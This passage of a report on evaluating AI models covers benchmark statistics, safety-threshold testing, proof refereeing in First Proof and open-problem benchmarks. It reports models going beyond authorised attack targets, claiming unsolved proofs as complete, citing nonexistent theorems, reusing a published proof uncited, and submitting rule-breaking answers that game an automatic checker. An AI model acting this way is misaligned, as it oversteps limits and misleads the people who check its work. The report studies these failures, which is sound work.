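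Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what remains after the general factor. It combined the benchmarks into weighted sums, called principal components, that capture as much of the variation in scores as possible. The largest component accounted for about half of the variance and weighted every benchmark positively. The second largest was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating software over many steps but relatively weak at vision and at FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models.

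The general factor may exist because models have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or because developers are working on many separate abilities at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in either case. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on software work and its models had not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If each ability takes separate work, a high general score is weak evidence about a specialised field that no developer has worked on. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the two models at the top of the ECI did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

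### Kearns's structured model

Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflects model size, since larger models do better at nearly everything. He tested this using the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, a model's parameter count influences its abilities, which determine its scores through a logistic curve, with error allowed at both steps.

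A conventional factor model, which assumes a straight-line relationship between ability and score, produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variance. The structured model produced three sizeable factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

The results don't fully support this conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the logistic curve but without the size term, and its three main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance, almost the same split as with the size term. The curve, rather than the size term, therefore seems to have broken up the general factor. Size clearly matters, but removing its effect from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something else must also make the same models good at many tasks.

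Kearns then tested how well each approach predicts results on a task left out of the analysis. On the best-scoring fifth of models, the structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. The improvement over principal components was not significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task about working out a person's schedule. BIG-Bench Hard contains no advanced mathematics, so the three factors can't show whether frontier models have a separate ability for it.

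The general factor is strong enough to make the ECI useful for comparing models whose overall scores are far apart. When comparing the leading models, domain scores matter at least as much as the overall score.

### Why correlations shrink among the best models

Most of the correlations above come from models that range from very weak to very strong, so they overstate how well one score predicts another among the best models. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

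Suppose scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, and each benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 1. The second score then has a predictable part, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and an unpredictable part, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44. Now consider only the top models, whose scores on the first benchmark have a quarter of the original spread. The predictable part shrinks to 0.225, but the unpredictable part stays at 0.44. The correlation within this group is

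r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation across all models and u is the group's standard deviation on the first benchmark divided by that of all models. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.25, this gives 0.46. The share of variance that one score explains in the other falls from 81% to 21%.

| Correlation across all models | With half the spread | With a quarter of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
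| 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and that the unpredictable part is equally large at every level. Neither assumption is quite true near a ceiling, so the results are approximate.

These are realistic starting values. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI is 0.90, which is somewhat inflated because the index includes each benchmark. The real loss of spread can be much greater than in the table. By early August 2026, the models in Epoch AI's table had ECIs from 54 to 162, while the top seven were all between 158.5 and 162.5. The standard deviation among those seven was about 1.7 points, slightly less than the standard error of a single model's ECI. Much of their order could therefore be due to chance.

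The same problem affects evidence that the index predicts other results. Ho and colleagues compared it with time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond. Among models whose index scores had a quarter of the spread, the 85% would fall to about 26%. METR's results cover models from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI notes that models so far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

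An evaluator using one benchmark to choose between frontier models should calculate the correlation among frontier models only and report the spread of their scores. The estimate will be imprecise because there are so few models. For example, a correlation of 0.46 among ten models has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8.

### Where to put the boundaries

If the evidence can't put the leading models in order, an evaluator can sort them into capability tiers, ranges of ability within which models count as equivalent. The boundaries should reflect differences that matter to users, not gaps that happen to appear between current scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* says the deeper problem is translating a benchmark score into what people care about. A user can't interpret an ECI of 160 until someone connects it to particular tasks.

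One way to do this is to choose a kind of task and a success rate, then solve the formula for ability. A model has an 80% chance of solving a question when

θ = b + ln(0.8/0.2)/a = b + 1.39/a

An expected score of 80% corresponds to an ECI of about 163 on WeirdML but only 152 on ARC-AGI, so the choice of task can move a tier boundary by 11 points. Evaluators should fix the task and the success rate before looking at the models' scores, or they will be tempted to put the boundary where it favours one model.

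The evaluator then needs to estimate how often models will end up in the wrong tier. Suppose the boundary is at an ability of 3 and two models have true abilities of 3.5 and 2.5. Each takes one of the 50-question tests from the earlier example. The pass mark is the expected number of correct answers for a model with an ability of exactly 3, rounded up to a whole number.

| Test | Pass mark | Chance that the stronger model fails | Chance that the weaker model passes |
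|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions of difficulty 0 | 48 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 questions of difficulty 3 | 25 | 3% | 5% |

For a scale like the ECI, where the evaluator has an estimate and a standard error, the approximate probability that a model's true ability is on the other side of the boundary is

Φ(−distance from the boundary / SE)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard error of 2 points, a boundary at 165 would put GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in different tiers, but each would have about a 30% chance of being in the wrong one. With a boundary at 160, both would be in the upper tier, and the chance of an error would be about 2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

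To keep this chance below 5%, an evaluator should leave a model unclassified if it is within about 3.3 points of a boundary. This makes the unclassified band about 6.6 points wide. The best ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the band covers between five and six months of progress. Tiers much narrower than that would mostly sort models by chance.

### Adaptive testing

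Adaptive testing reaches a given precision with fewer questions by choosing each one in the light of earlier answers:

1. Estimate the difficulty of a large pool of questions from the results of earlier models.
2. Start the new model on a question of middling difficulty.
3. Re-estimate its ability after each answer.
4. Ask the remaining question that supplies the most information at that ability.
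5. Stop when the standard error is small enough.

If the aim is only to place a model above or below a boundary, the evaluator can instead ask questions at the boundary's difficulty and stop once the result is clear. A simple rule is to stop when the model's right and wrong answers differ by six. With the boundary at 3 and a = 1, a model at 3.5 or 2.5 would be placed on the wrong side about 5% of the time. The test would take 22 questions on average, compared with about 42 for a fixed-length test with the same error rate. A model exactly on the boundary would take 36 questions on average and would be equally likely to be placed on either side.

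The main obstacle to adaptive testing in research mathematics is the small pool of problems. Only some of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 will be close in difficulty to any given tier boundary. Adaptive testing also uses the most informative questions repeatedly, which increases the risk of contamination. It relies on difficulties estimated from older models, so if different questions are hard for a new model, the procedure will choose the wrong questions and give too small a standard error.

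### Safety thresholds and saturated tests

Some boundaries between tiers have practical consequences. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section assessing the model's capabilities under the framework. According to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, OpenAI announced shortly before the launch that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

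The company's evidence included a saturated test, ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100% without its production safeguards. A perfect score can show that a model has crossed a threshold only if the threshold isn't too far above the difficulty of the questions. If a model solves all 50 questions on a test of difficulty 0 with a = 1, its ability is at least 2.8, with 95% confidence, but the test sets no upper limit. A model with an ability of 3 would get a perfect score about 9% of the time, and a model with an ability of 6 about 88% of the time. The result would therefore show that the model had crossed a threshold at 2, but not whether it had crossed one at 5.

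Therefore, only a poor result can show that a model is below a threshold, and only on questions that any model above the threshold could solve. The evaluator also has to be confident that the model was trying and that the harness did not limit its performance.

ExploitBench is also limited because a model might turn every known flaw into a working attack and still be unable to find a new one in a well-defended system.

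OpenAI also used harder tests and outside experts. On ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into attacks, OpenAI reports 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are far from both 0% and 100%, so they are much more informative about the gap between the models. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. If all the questions in each test were equally difficult and had a = 1, GPT-6 Astra's lead would be 0.5 units on ExploitGym and 2.4 units on the version of ExploitBench built from recent flaws, where the scores were 39.0% and 5.5%. A single ability with equal discrimination can't explain both results. A score of 42.4% also doesn't determine whether a model is above or below "Critical", so someone still has to judge what a model with that score could do to a real target.

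A score of zero on a test of bad behaviour has the same weakness as a perfect score on a test of ability. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond the target they are authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. If the test had 100 independent cases, a true rate of up to 3% could still produce a result of zero, and that rate could mean many incidents in a widely used model.

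Transcripts can help here, as with other saturated benchmarks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* found that much of the useful evidence in cybersecurity came from how models used their tools. Removing the tool interactions from the transcripts raised the squared error of the predictions from 0.20 to 0.79. A laboratory is best placed to use this method on its own models because it normally has their complete transcripts, including the reasoning it hides from outsiders.

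The laboratory also has to decide how much doubt it will accept. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, it should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 10%. It can leave them out only if the model's estimated ability is at least 1.28 standard errors below the threshold, which is 0.36 units with the well-matched test in the earlier example and 0.85 with the easy one. After a perfect score, the laboratory should assume that the model has crossed the threshold unless other evidence rules it out.

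## Do final-answer scores predict proof writing?

Final-answer scores measure only how well models produce answers, even after an evaluator has corrected the answer key, fixed the run conditions and calculated the error bars. Mathematicians mostly need proofs. To find out whether the models with the best answers also write the best proofs, experts have to read and mark those proofs.

### What a final answer leaves unchecked

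In many problems, the answer is the largest or smallest number with some property. A full solution needs an example that reaches this number and a proof that no example can do better. A model with a Python tool can search for examples and submit the best value it finds. If that value is correct, the model gets full marks for the final answer without attempting a proof.

Models can also extrapolate from small cases. Suppose a question asks for the greatest number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of n points on it. For one to five points, the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A model that extends the doubling pattern will get the right answer for five points but the wrong one for six, which give 31 regions, not 32. Most patterns in benchmark questions do hold, so a model that relies on them without proof will usually score well.

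The First Proof project sets AI systems unpublished research problems and has mathematicians referee the proofs. Four of the ten problems in its second batch had a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro apparently answered all four correctly, but the referees accepted only two of its proofs. One of the rejected proofs concerned whether a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that the model reached the right conclusion and presented the proof as complete. However, it had cited a theorem as holding everywhere when the theorem holds only almost everywhere, and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in that distinction.

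Four questions are a very small sample, and a model could get two right by guessing. FrontierMath's answers are much harder to guess, so the difference there should be smaller.

### The gap in 2025

In March 2025, strong models could produce correct answers to contest problems but could rarely write correct proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and had experienced judges mark each proof from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. Several of these models could already solve most problems on AIME, the contest American students take to qualify for the USAMO. The judges found that models often generalised from small cases without proof, and that they claimed to have solved problems they had not.

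FrontierMath scores were misleading in a similar way. When OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25%, Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer expected the model to easily win gold at the IMO. A few weeks later, o3-mini scored 32% in OpenAI's strongest setup. A former IMO silver medallist then tried the public version of o3-mini on problems from KöMaL, a monthly Hungarian contest for school students. The model solved about 40% of the five-point problems and very few of the six-point ones, roughly the level of the best Hungarian student in eighth grade.

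The medallist blamed the format more than the model. In contests with numerical answers, the main idea is often obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is calculating correctly. Contest setters find it surprisingly hard to write numerical-answer problems that also need an original idea. If FrontierMath's problem writers had the same difficulty, a score of 30% could mean that the model had solved the problems that needed the fewest ideas. OpenAI's own figures fit this explanation, since o3-mini did almost as well on the hardest tier as on the whole benchmark. A later rise to 60% would be hard to interpret, because the model could have solved more problems of this kind or become better at reasoning.

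OpenAI's 32% also came from a run with far more computation than the public could use, while the KöMaL test was informal and allowed only a few attempts per problem. The KöMaL test is therefore good evidence that a published FrontierMath score did not predict what a user would get, but weaker evidence about how much of the shortfall came from the need to write proofs.

### From olympiads to university mathematics

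The gap narrowed quickly. In July 2025, only four months after the USAMO study, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the IMO (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026), as many points as five complete solutions to the six problems would earn. The model was not available to the public, so part of the improvement reflects the difference between a company's internal systems and the products it sells.

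By early 2026, the best public models could also prove many university-level results, but not equally well in every field. On the proof benchmark *QEDBench* (2026), human graders gave Gemini 3.0 Pro an average of 0.91, apparently out of 1. GPT-5 Pro averaged 0.72 in discrete mathematics and 0.74 in graph theory, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.63 and 0.50 in the same fields. A single overall mathematics score would not have shown these weaknesses.

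### First Proof's first batch

University exercises resemble material that models have seen in training. First Proof's organisers, a group of research mathematicians, wanted problems that had come up in research and had no published solution. For the first batch, in February 2026, they took ten such problems from their own work, each with a proof of at most five pages.

Before releasing the problems, the organisers tried many of them on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, with one attempt each. *First Proof* (2026) reports that the models struggled with many of them. The organisers did not rerun the models or discuss the problems with them, though they expected that doing so would have improved the answers. They then posted the problems online and gave everyone a week to try them.

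According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems. The organisers did not grade the submissions, and some were almost impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much people had helped the systems.

OpenAI's entry shows both problems. The company first thought six of its ten proofs were probably correct, but withdrew one after reading the official commentary. It used an internal model that was still in training, which solved two problems at the start and more as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked promising, asked for clearer versions of some proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts on some problems. OpenAI said the process fell short of a controlled evaluation. Its five likely successes show what a team with an unreleased model could do in a week,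 but they are not comparable with a pass@1 score.

### The second batch

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. A system could enter only if it used publicly available models and its developers agreed to publish the code, logs and output. It received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to produce its proofs without human help. OpenAI and three academic teams accepted these terms. The rules excluded Google's specialised mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos because they were not public (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

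The contributing mathematicians had first tried their problems on several public models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit and through a service that did not keep the questions. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. The screening did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the most powerful version of GPT-5.5, because it was not available on those terms.

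Thirty specialists then met at Harvard to referee the proofs. The organisers had replaced the systems' names with animal names, and two or three referees read each submission. They could rate a proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The top two ratings counted as a pass. A proof with a mistake could get "minor revisions" only if the referee was so sure a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction. Bad writing or missing citations could not make a correct proof fail.

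| System | Main base model | Passed | Essentially flawless | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 2 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil submitted only nine proofs because of errors in OpenAI's service. It would probably have passed the tenth problem too, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it on its own. The missing proof is one reason reports of ProofCouncil's score differ. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ProofCouncil passed six or seven problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed four or five, and explains that some proofs were borderline.

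Momus's low score is weak evidence about its design. Timeouts corrupted parts of its run, and it used a model that had failed all ten problems in the screening. The other three systems used a model that was not in the screening.

ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and passed one or two more problems. Moonshot cost 41 times as much and passed no more problems than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil spent 61% of its budget on the three problems that no system solved. It solved four of the others for less than $90 each.

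The time that people had needed was a poor guide to what the systems could do.

| Field | Contributors' estimate of the work | Submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
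| Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

The systems did best on problems close to existing results. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the problems they left unsolved tended to be further from the published literature. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team thought that on some of these the systems had lacked one unexpected idea, and that on others they had the right plan but could not complete the details.

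### Can an AI grade the proofs instead?

Expert refereeing is slow and expensive, but the referees rarely disagreed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, list every referee's recommendation for the second batch. On 38 of the 39 submissions, all the referees agreed about whether the proof should pass. On the other, a topology proof, two referees would have passed it and one would not.

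*QEDBench* found that some AI judges gave higher marks than people did. Llama 4 Maverick was the most lenient, with marks that were 0.36 higher on average. This is more than the difference between Gemini 3.0 Pro's overall score and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score in discrete mathematics.

Models are especially lenient towards their own work. Jiang and colleagues had AI agents review their own intermediate results from the second batch, and the agents rejected only 3 of 831. A separate AI verifier checked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20 (about 10%), and one proof that the system had counted as a success no longer counted. The sample was not random and the verifier could make mistakes, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

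*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the refereed proofs to test AI graders. It leaves out one system whose proofs contained many errors, along with any other proofs on which the referees disagreed. This makes the reference grades more reliable, but an AI grader that matches them well may still do badly on proofs that experts find hard to judge.

### The third batch

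First Proof changed the scoring for its third batch, in October 2026. Referees now marked correctness, exposition and attribution on separate scales. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a system passed a problem if its average was at least 0.5. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof could lose points, while a blank or openly partial solution scored zero.

If a right proof scored 1, a wrong one −1 and no submission 0, a system with probability p of being right would expect to score 2p − 1 by submitting. It should therefore submit only when it estimates that p is above 1/2. This scoring would reward systems that can detect their own failed proofs, which matters to a mathematician who has to check the results.

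The new problems had proofs of up to 12 pages, compared with eight in the second batch. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five systems and their base models.

| System | Base models | Web search | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
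| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

Every problem had at least one correct solution. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. That is about $210 per solved problem for ProofCouncil and $5 for GPT-6 Astra. ProofCouncil solved two more of the ten problems, at an extra cost of about $926 each, but a lead that small could easily be due to chance. For the price of one ProofCouncil run, a mathematician could run GPT-6 Astra about 50 times, but would then have to find the correct proofs among the results.

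The results don't show which company has the best model for proofs. Anthropic's Siege submitted no proof for five of the problems and may have held back some correct ones. Of the five proofs it did submit, three passed. It also used Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort instead of one of Anthropic's Fable models, while OpenAI's model ran at maximum effort.

Jiang and colleagues later ran Ansatz, their own harness for GPT-6 Astra, on the same ten problems without web access. It solved eight within the time limit and a ninth once they lifted it. An AI verifier accepted these proofs and a second model then compared their conclusions with the published answers, but no human referee read the proofs. Comparing conclusions is close to final-answer grading, so Ansatz's nine solutions are not equivalent to ProofCouncil's.

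### Does the ranking carry over?

The best evidence that final-answer scores predict proof writing is that the two have risen together. GPT-5.5 reportedly scored 72.5% on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five of ten problems in First Proof's second batch. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 and passed seven problems in the third batch. But scores on almost any two mathematics tests will rise together as models improve, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches because the problems and scoring changed.

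First Proof can hardly test yet whether current models with higher final-answer scores also write better proofs. Three of the five systems in the third batch used GPT-6 Astra, so the batch compares only three main base models. A final-answer ranking of three models would exactly match the proof ranking by chance one time in six. The three systems that used GPT-6 Astra passed nine, seven and four problems, so the harness also mattered at least as much as the base model.

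A high final-answer score is therefore a better guide to proof writing than it was in early 2025, when models that solved most AIME problems earned almost nothing on the USAMO. It is a reasonable first filter for choosing models to test on proofs, but it is not good enough to rank the leading ones, especially since Tier 4 has almost no room left above GPT-6 Astra's score.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

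Humanize was the first entrant in First Proof to use an open-weight model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in summer 2026. Its run cost about $2,000, and every proof it submitted contained major errors. The organisers concluded that open-weight systems are much further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks, where Epoch AI had measured a gap of roughly four months in May.

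The difference between Humanize and GPT-6 Astra is too large to be plausibly due to chance. If the two were equally good, a split of seven problems to none would happen less than 2% of the time. But ten problems are too few to distinguish Humanize from the weaker closed systems. A four-to-none split, as with MerLean, would happen about 13% of the time, and a three-to-none split, as with Siege, 25% of the time. A system with a 26% chance of solving each problem would solve none in about one of every 20 batches of ten.

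Humanize's harness may also have lowered its score. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed four of the ten problems, three fewer than the model passed without a harness, so an entrant's result can understate what its model can do. Nobody ran Kimi K3 alone or inside ProofCouncil, so the results don't show how much the model and the harness each contributed to Humanize's score. The lack of web search probably mattered less, since Ansatz did well without it, although a weaker model may depend more on looking things up.

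The all-or-nothing measure exaggerates differences in ability. Suppose a proof has ten difficult steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 74% of such proofs, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete 11%. However, this can't explain why the lag in *months* should be longer, because last spring's frontier models would have faced the same standard. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five of ten problems in the second batch, four months before the third. If Humanize had been equally capable and the problems equally hard, it would have had about a 0.1% chance of passing none in the third batch. That batch may have been harder, but it would have to be much harder to make that result likely.

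The referees' impression also suggests a longer lag. They found Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. If they are right, Kimi K3 was at least six to eight months behind when it came out, depending on its release month. GPT-5.2 Pro did not take the same test, so this estimate rests on the referees' informed opinion.

Some of Epoch AI's evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. If so, a longer lag on unpublished problems would not be surprising, and it could appear on any new and difficult task, not just in mathematics.

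The batch is strong evidence that this system was far behind GPT-6 Astra and fairly good evidence that it was more than four months behind. It is weak evidence about open-weight models as a group, because only one was tested. First Proof plans to test open-weight and closed systems separately in January 2027 to find out how the open-weight ones fail. The comparison would be much more informative with several open-weight entrants, at least one of them without a harness.

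### What the referees saw beyond correctness

Referees in the second batch often found that proofs worked out routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one. One of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proofs was clear until the crucial point, where it relied on "standard arguments" that were insufficient and cited well-known works that were irrelevant. In the metric geometry problem, the same model cited an earlier paper by the problem's author for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. A reader who trusted the citation would have found the rest of the proof valid.

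Citations were poor even in correct proofs. Of the 39 submissions, at least 23 had missing or incorrect references. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. ProofCouncil's version followed Schwartz's paper almost line by line in places and reused its labels, but never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author who did this would be accused of plagiarism. The proofs still passed because the rules put correctness first. These proofs show that the systems can recognise a relevant argument and transfer it to a new setting, which is useful in research but different from finding an original one.

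Some proofs were original. ProofCouncil's solution to the stochastic equations problem used a different approach from the human solution and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

The third batch's separate marks for citation and exposition show that citation has improved more than writing. Referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil earned full marks for exposition on four problems, but about a third of its solutions had a negative average mark. Referees of the earlier batch had complained about missing figures, undefined terms and proofs that were correct line by line but did not explain why the result was true.

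Unfamiliar reasoning can also make proofs harder to check. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human proofs with proofs by Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and finds that AI and human proofs are more likely to diverge when the proof is more complex. Specialists may therefore have the most trouble following a model's reasoning on problems with complex proofs, where their judgement matters most.

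## Using unsolved problems as test questions

The mathematicians who wrote First Proof's problems already had proofs of them. Some evaluators go further and use open problems, which nobody has solved. A model can't have memorised a full solution or found one on the web, because none exists. A correct answer also adds to mathematical knowledge. However, answers are harder to grade because the evaluator has no answer key.

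Using open problems doesn't rule out every kind of contamination, because most of a solution may already be in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a spectrum from copying a known proof to recombining known techniques, which is common in ordinary research. Experts may need a long time to decide where a solution falls on this spectrum.

### Why announced solutions are not a measurement

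By the summer of 2026, AI systems had solved several well-known open problems. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable 5 had found. These results show that AI can solve such problems, but not how often it succeeds.

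In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao argues that most evidence of this kind does not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom divide his criticism into four shortcomings and add the fifth below.

1. Reporting bias: companies announce successes but not failures. Ten solved problems would be impressive if the model had tried 20, but much less so if it had tried 2,000.
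2. Undisclosed costs: readers often don't know how many attempts a solution took or how much computation it used.
3. Human help: a skilled mathematician may have steered the model, and the prompts are rarely public.
4. Contamination: it is often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.
5. No comparison between models: developers don't run different models on the same problems, so outsiders can't tell which model is better or when models first became able to solve them.

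An evaluator can deal with most of these difficulties by fixing a list of problems in advance, running every model under the same published conditions and reporting all the failures. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such a list a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. These steps don't address contamination, but choosing open problems reduces it.

### Checking an object with a program

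Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, collected 113 such problems for a benchmark called HorizonMath. Mathematicians had already solved ten, which are included for calibration. A model has to find an exact formula for a constant, beat a published record or construct an object that nobody has found.

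The program checks a formula by comparing its value with a reference value to as many as 20 digits. One problem is to find a formula for an integral that is roughly 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro found a short expression that matches the integral to 140 digits. Wang and colleagues treat such answers as strong conjectures because numerical agreement is not a proof.

A model can also match the number without finding a formula, for example by submitting code that calculates the integral numerically. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject answers that contain forbidden operations, and its scores depend heavily on this AI judge. The judge rejected 16 matching answers from GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort and passed 13. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, 50 matching answers broke the rules.

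GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 11.5%, with 13 accepted answers. Seven of those were to calibration problems, so it solved only six of the 103 open problems, or about 6%. No model from another developer solved any of the open problems.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has 50 problems, each with its own verifier, a program that checks answers. Some verifiers accept strong evidence in place of proof. For example, if a problem asks for a construction that works for every positive integer, the verifier can only test the model's method on a selection of large integers.

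The programs that check answers can also reject correct solutions. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers were too likely to reject a correct answer. It later removed another because the counterexample, if there is one, might be too large to check.

The larger limitation is that most research problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not for a specific mathematical object. Even when an object could settle whether a statement is true, it can usually only prove it or only disprove it. For example, a verifier could check a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers, but not a proof of it.

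For the same reason, some of the problems may have no solution that a verifier could accept. Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that the share without one is very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40%. That would leave between 30 and 45 of the 50 problems solvable. A model that solved 30 might therefore have solved all the solvable problems or only two-thirds of them. Daniel Litt, a mathematician on the benchmark's editorial board, concludes that nobody will know when the benchmark is saturated.

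Human help also makes it hard to decide whether a solution should count as the AI's. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, although the team consisted of three people and Claude. The day before, it had credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, because the authors could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September, it introduced a "human + AI" label and reclassified several problems.

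### Checking a formal proof

The alternative is to require a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This works for general statements as well as constructions. The evaluator writes the conjecture in Lean, and the model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair question. The only unsolvable tasks are conjectures that can't be proved or disproved from Lean's axioms.

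Errors are most likely in translating a conjecture into Lean. If the Lean statement doesn't match the original, a model may prove something easier. This is a risk in OEIS Open, a benchmark of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, because an AI system selected and translated them. Reviewers found no mistranslations among 44 that an earlier system had solved, but Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, thinks some are likely to remain.

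Proof checkers can also give different results. One accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 of the conjectures. Another rejected five of those solutions because of an unusual defect in the Lean statements, but accepted two others that the first had run out of resources while checking. Its total was 144, so the score changed by less than one percentage point.

Requiring proofs in Lean also excludes problems that its mathematical library, Mathlib, can't yet express. Even when a problem can be stated, the proof may rely on theorems missing from the library. The proof that disproved the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because of one such theorem. A model may therefore find a correct argument and still fail the test.

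| Benchmark | Problems | What counts as a solution | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath | 113, including ten already solved | A formula or object that passes a program's checks | 11.5% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 | An object or algorithm that passes a custom program | No percentage score |
| OEIS Open | 492 | A Lean proof or disproof | 30% at $50 per problem |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | A Lean proof or disproof | 3% at launch, at $300 per problem |

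### FrontierMath Erdős

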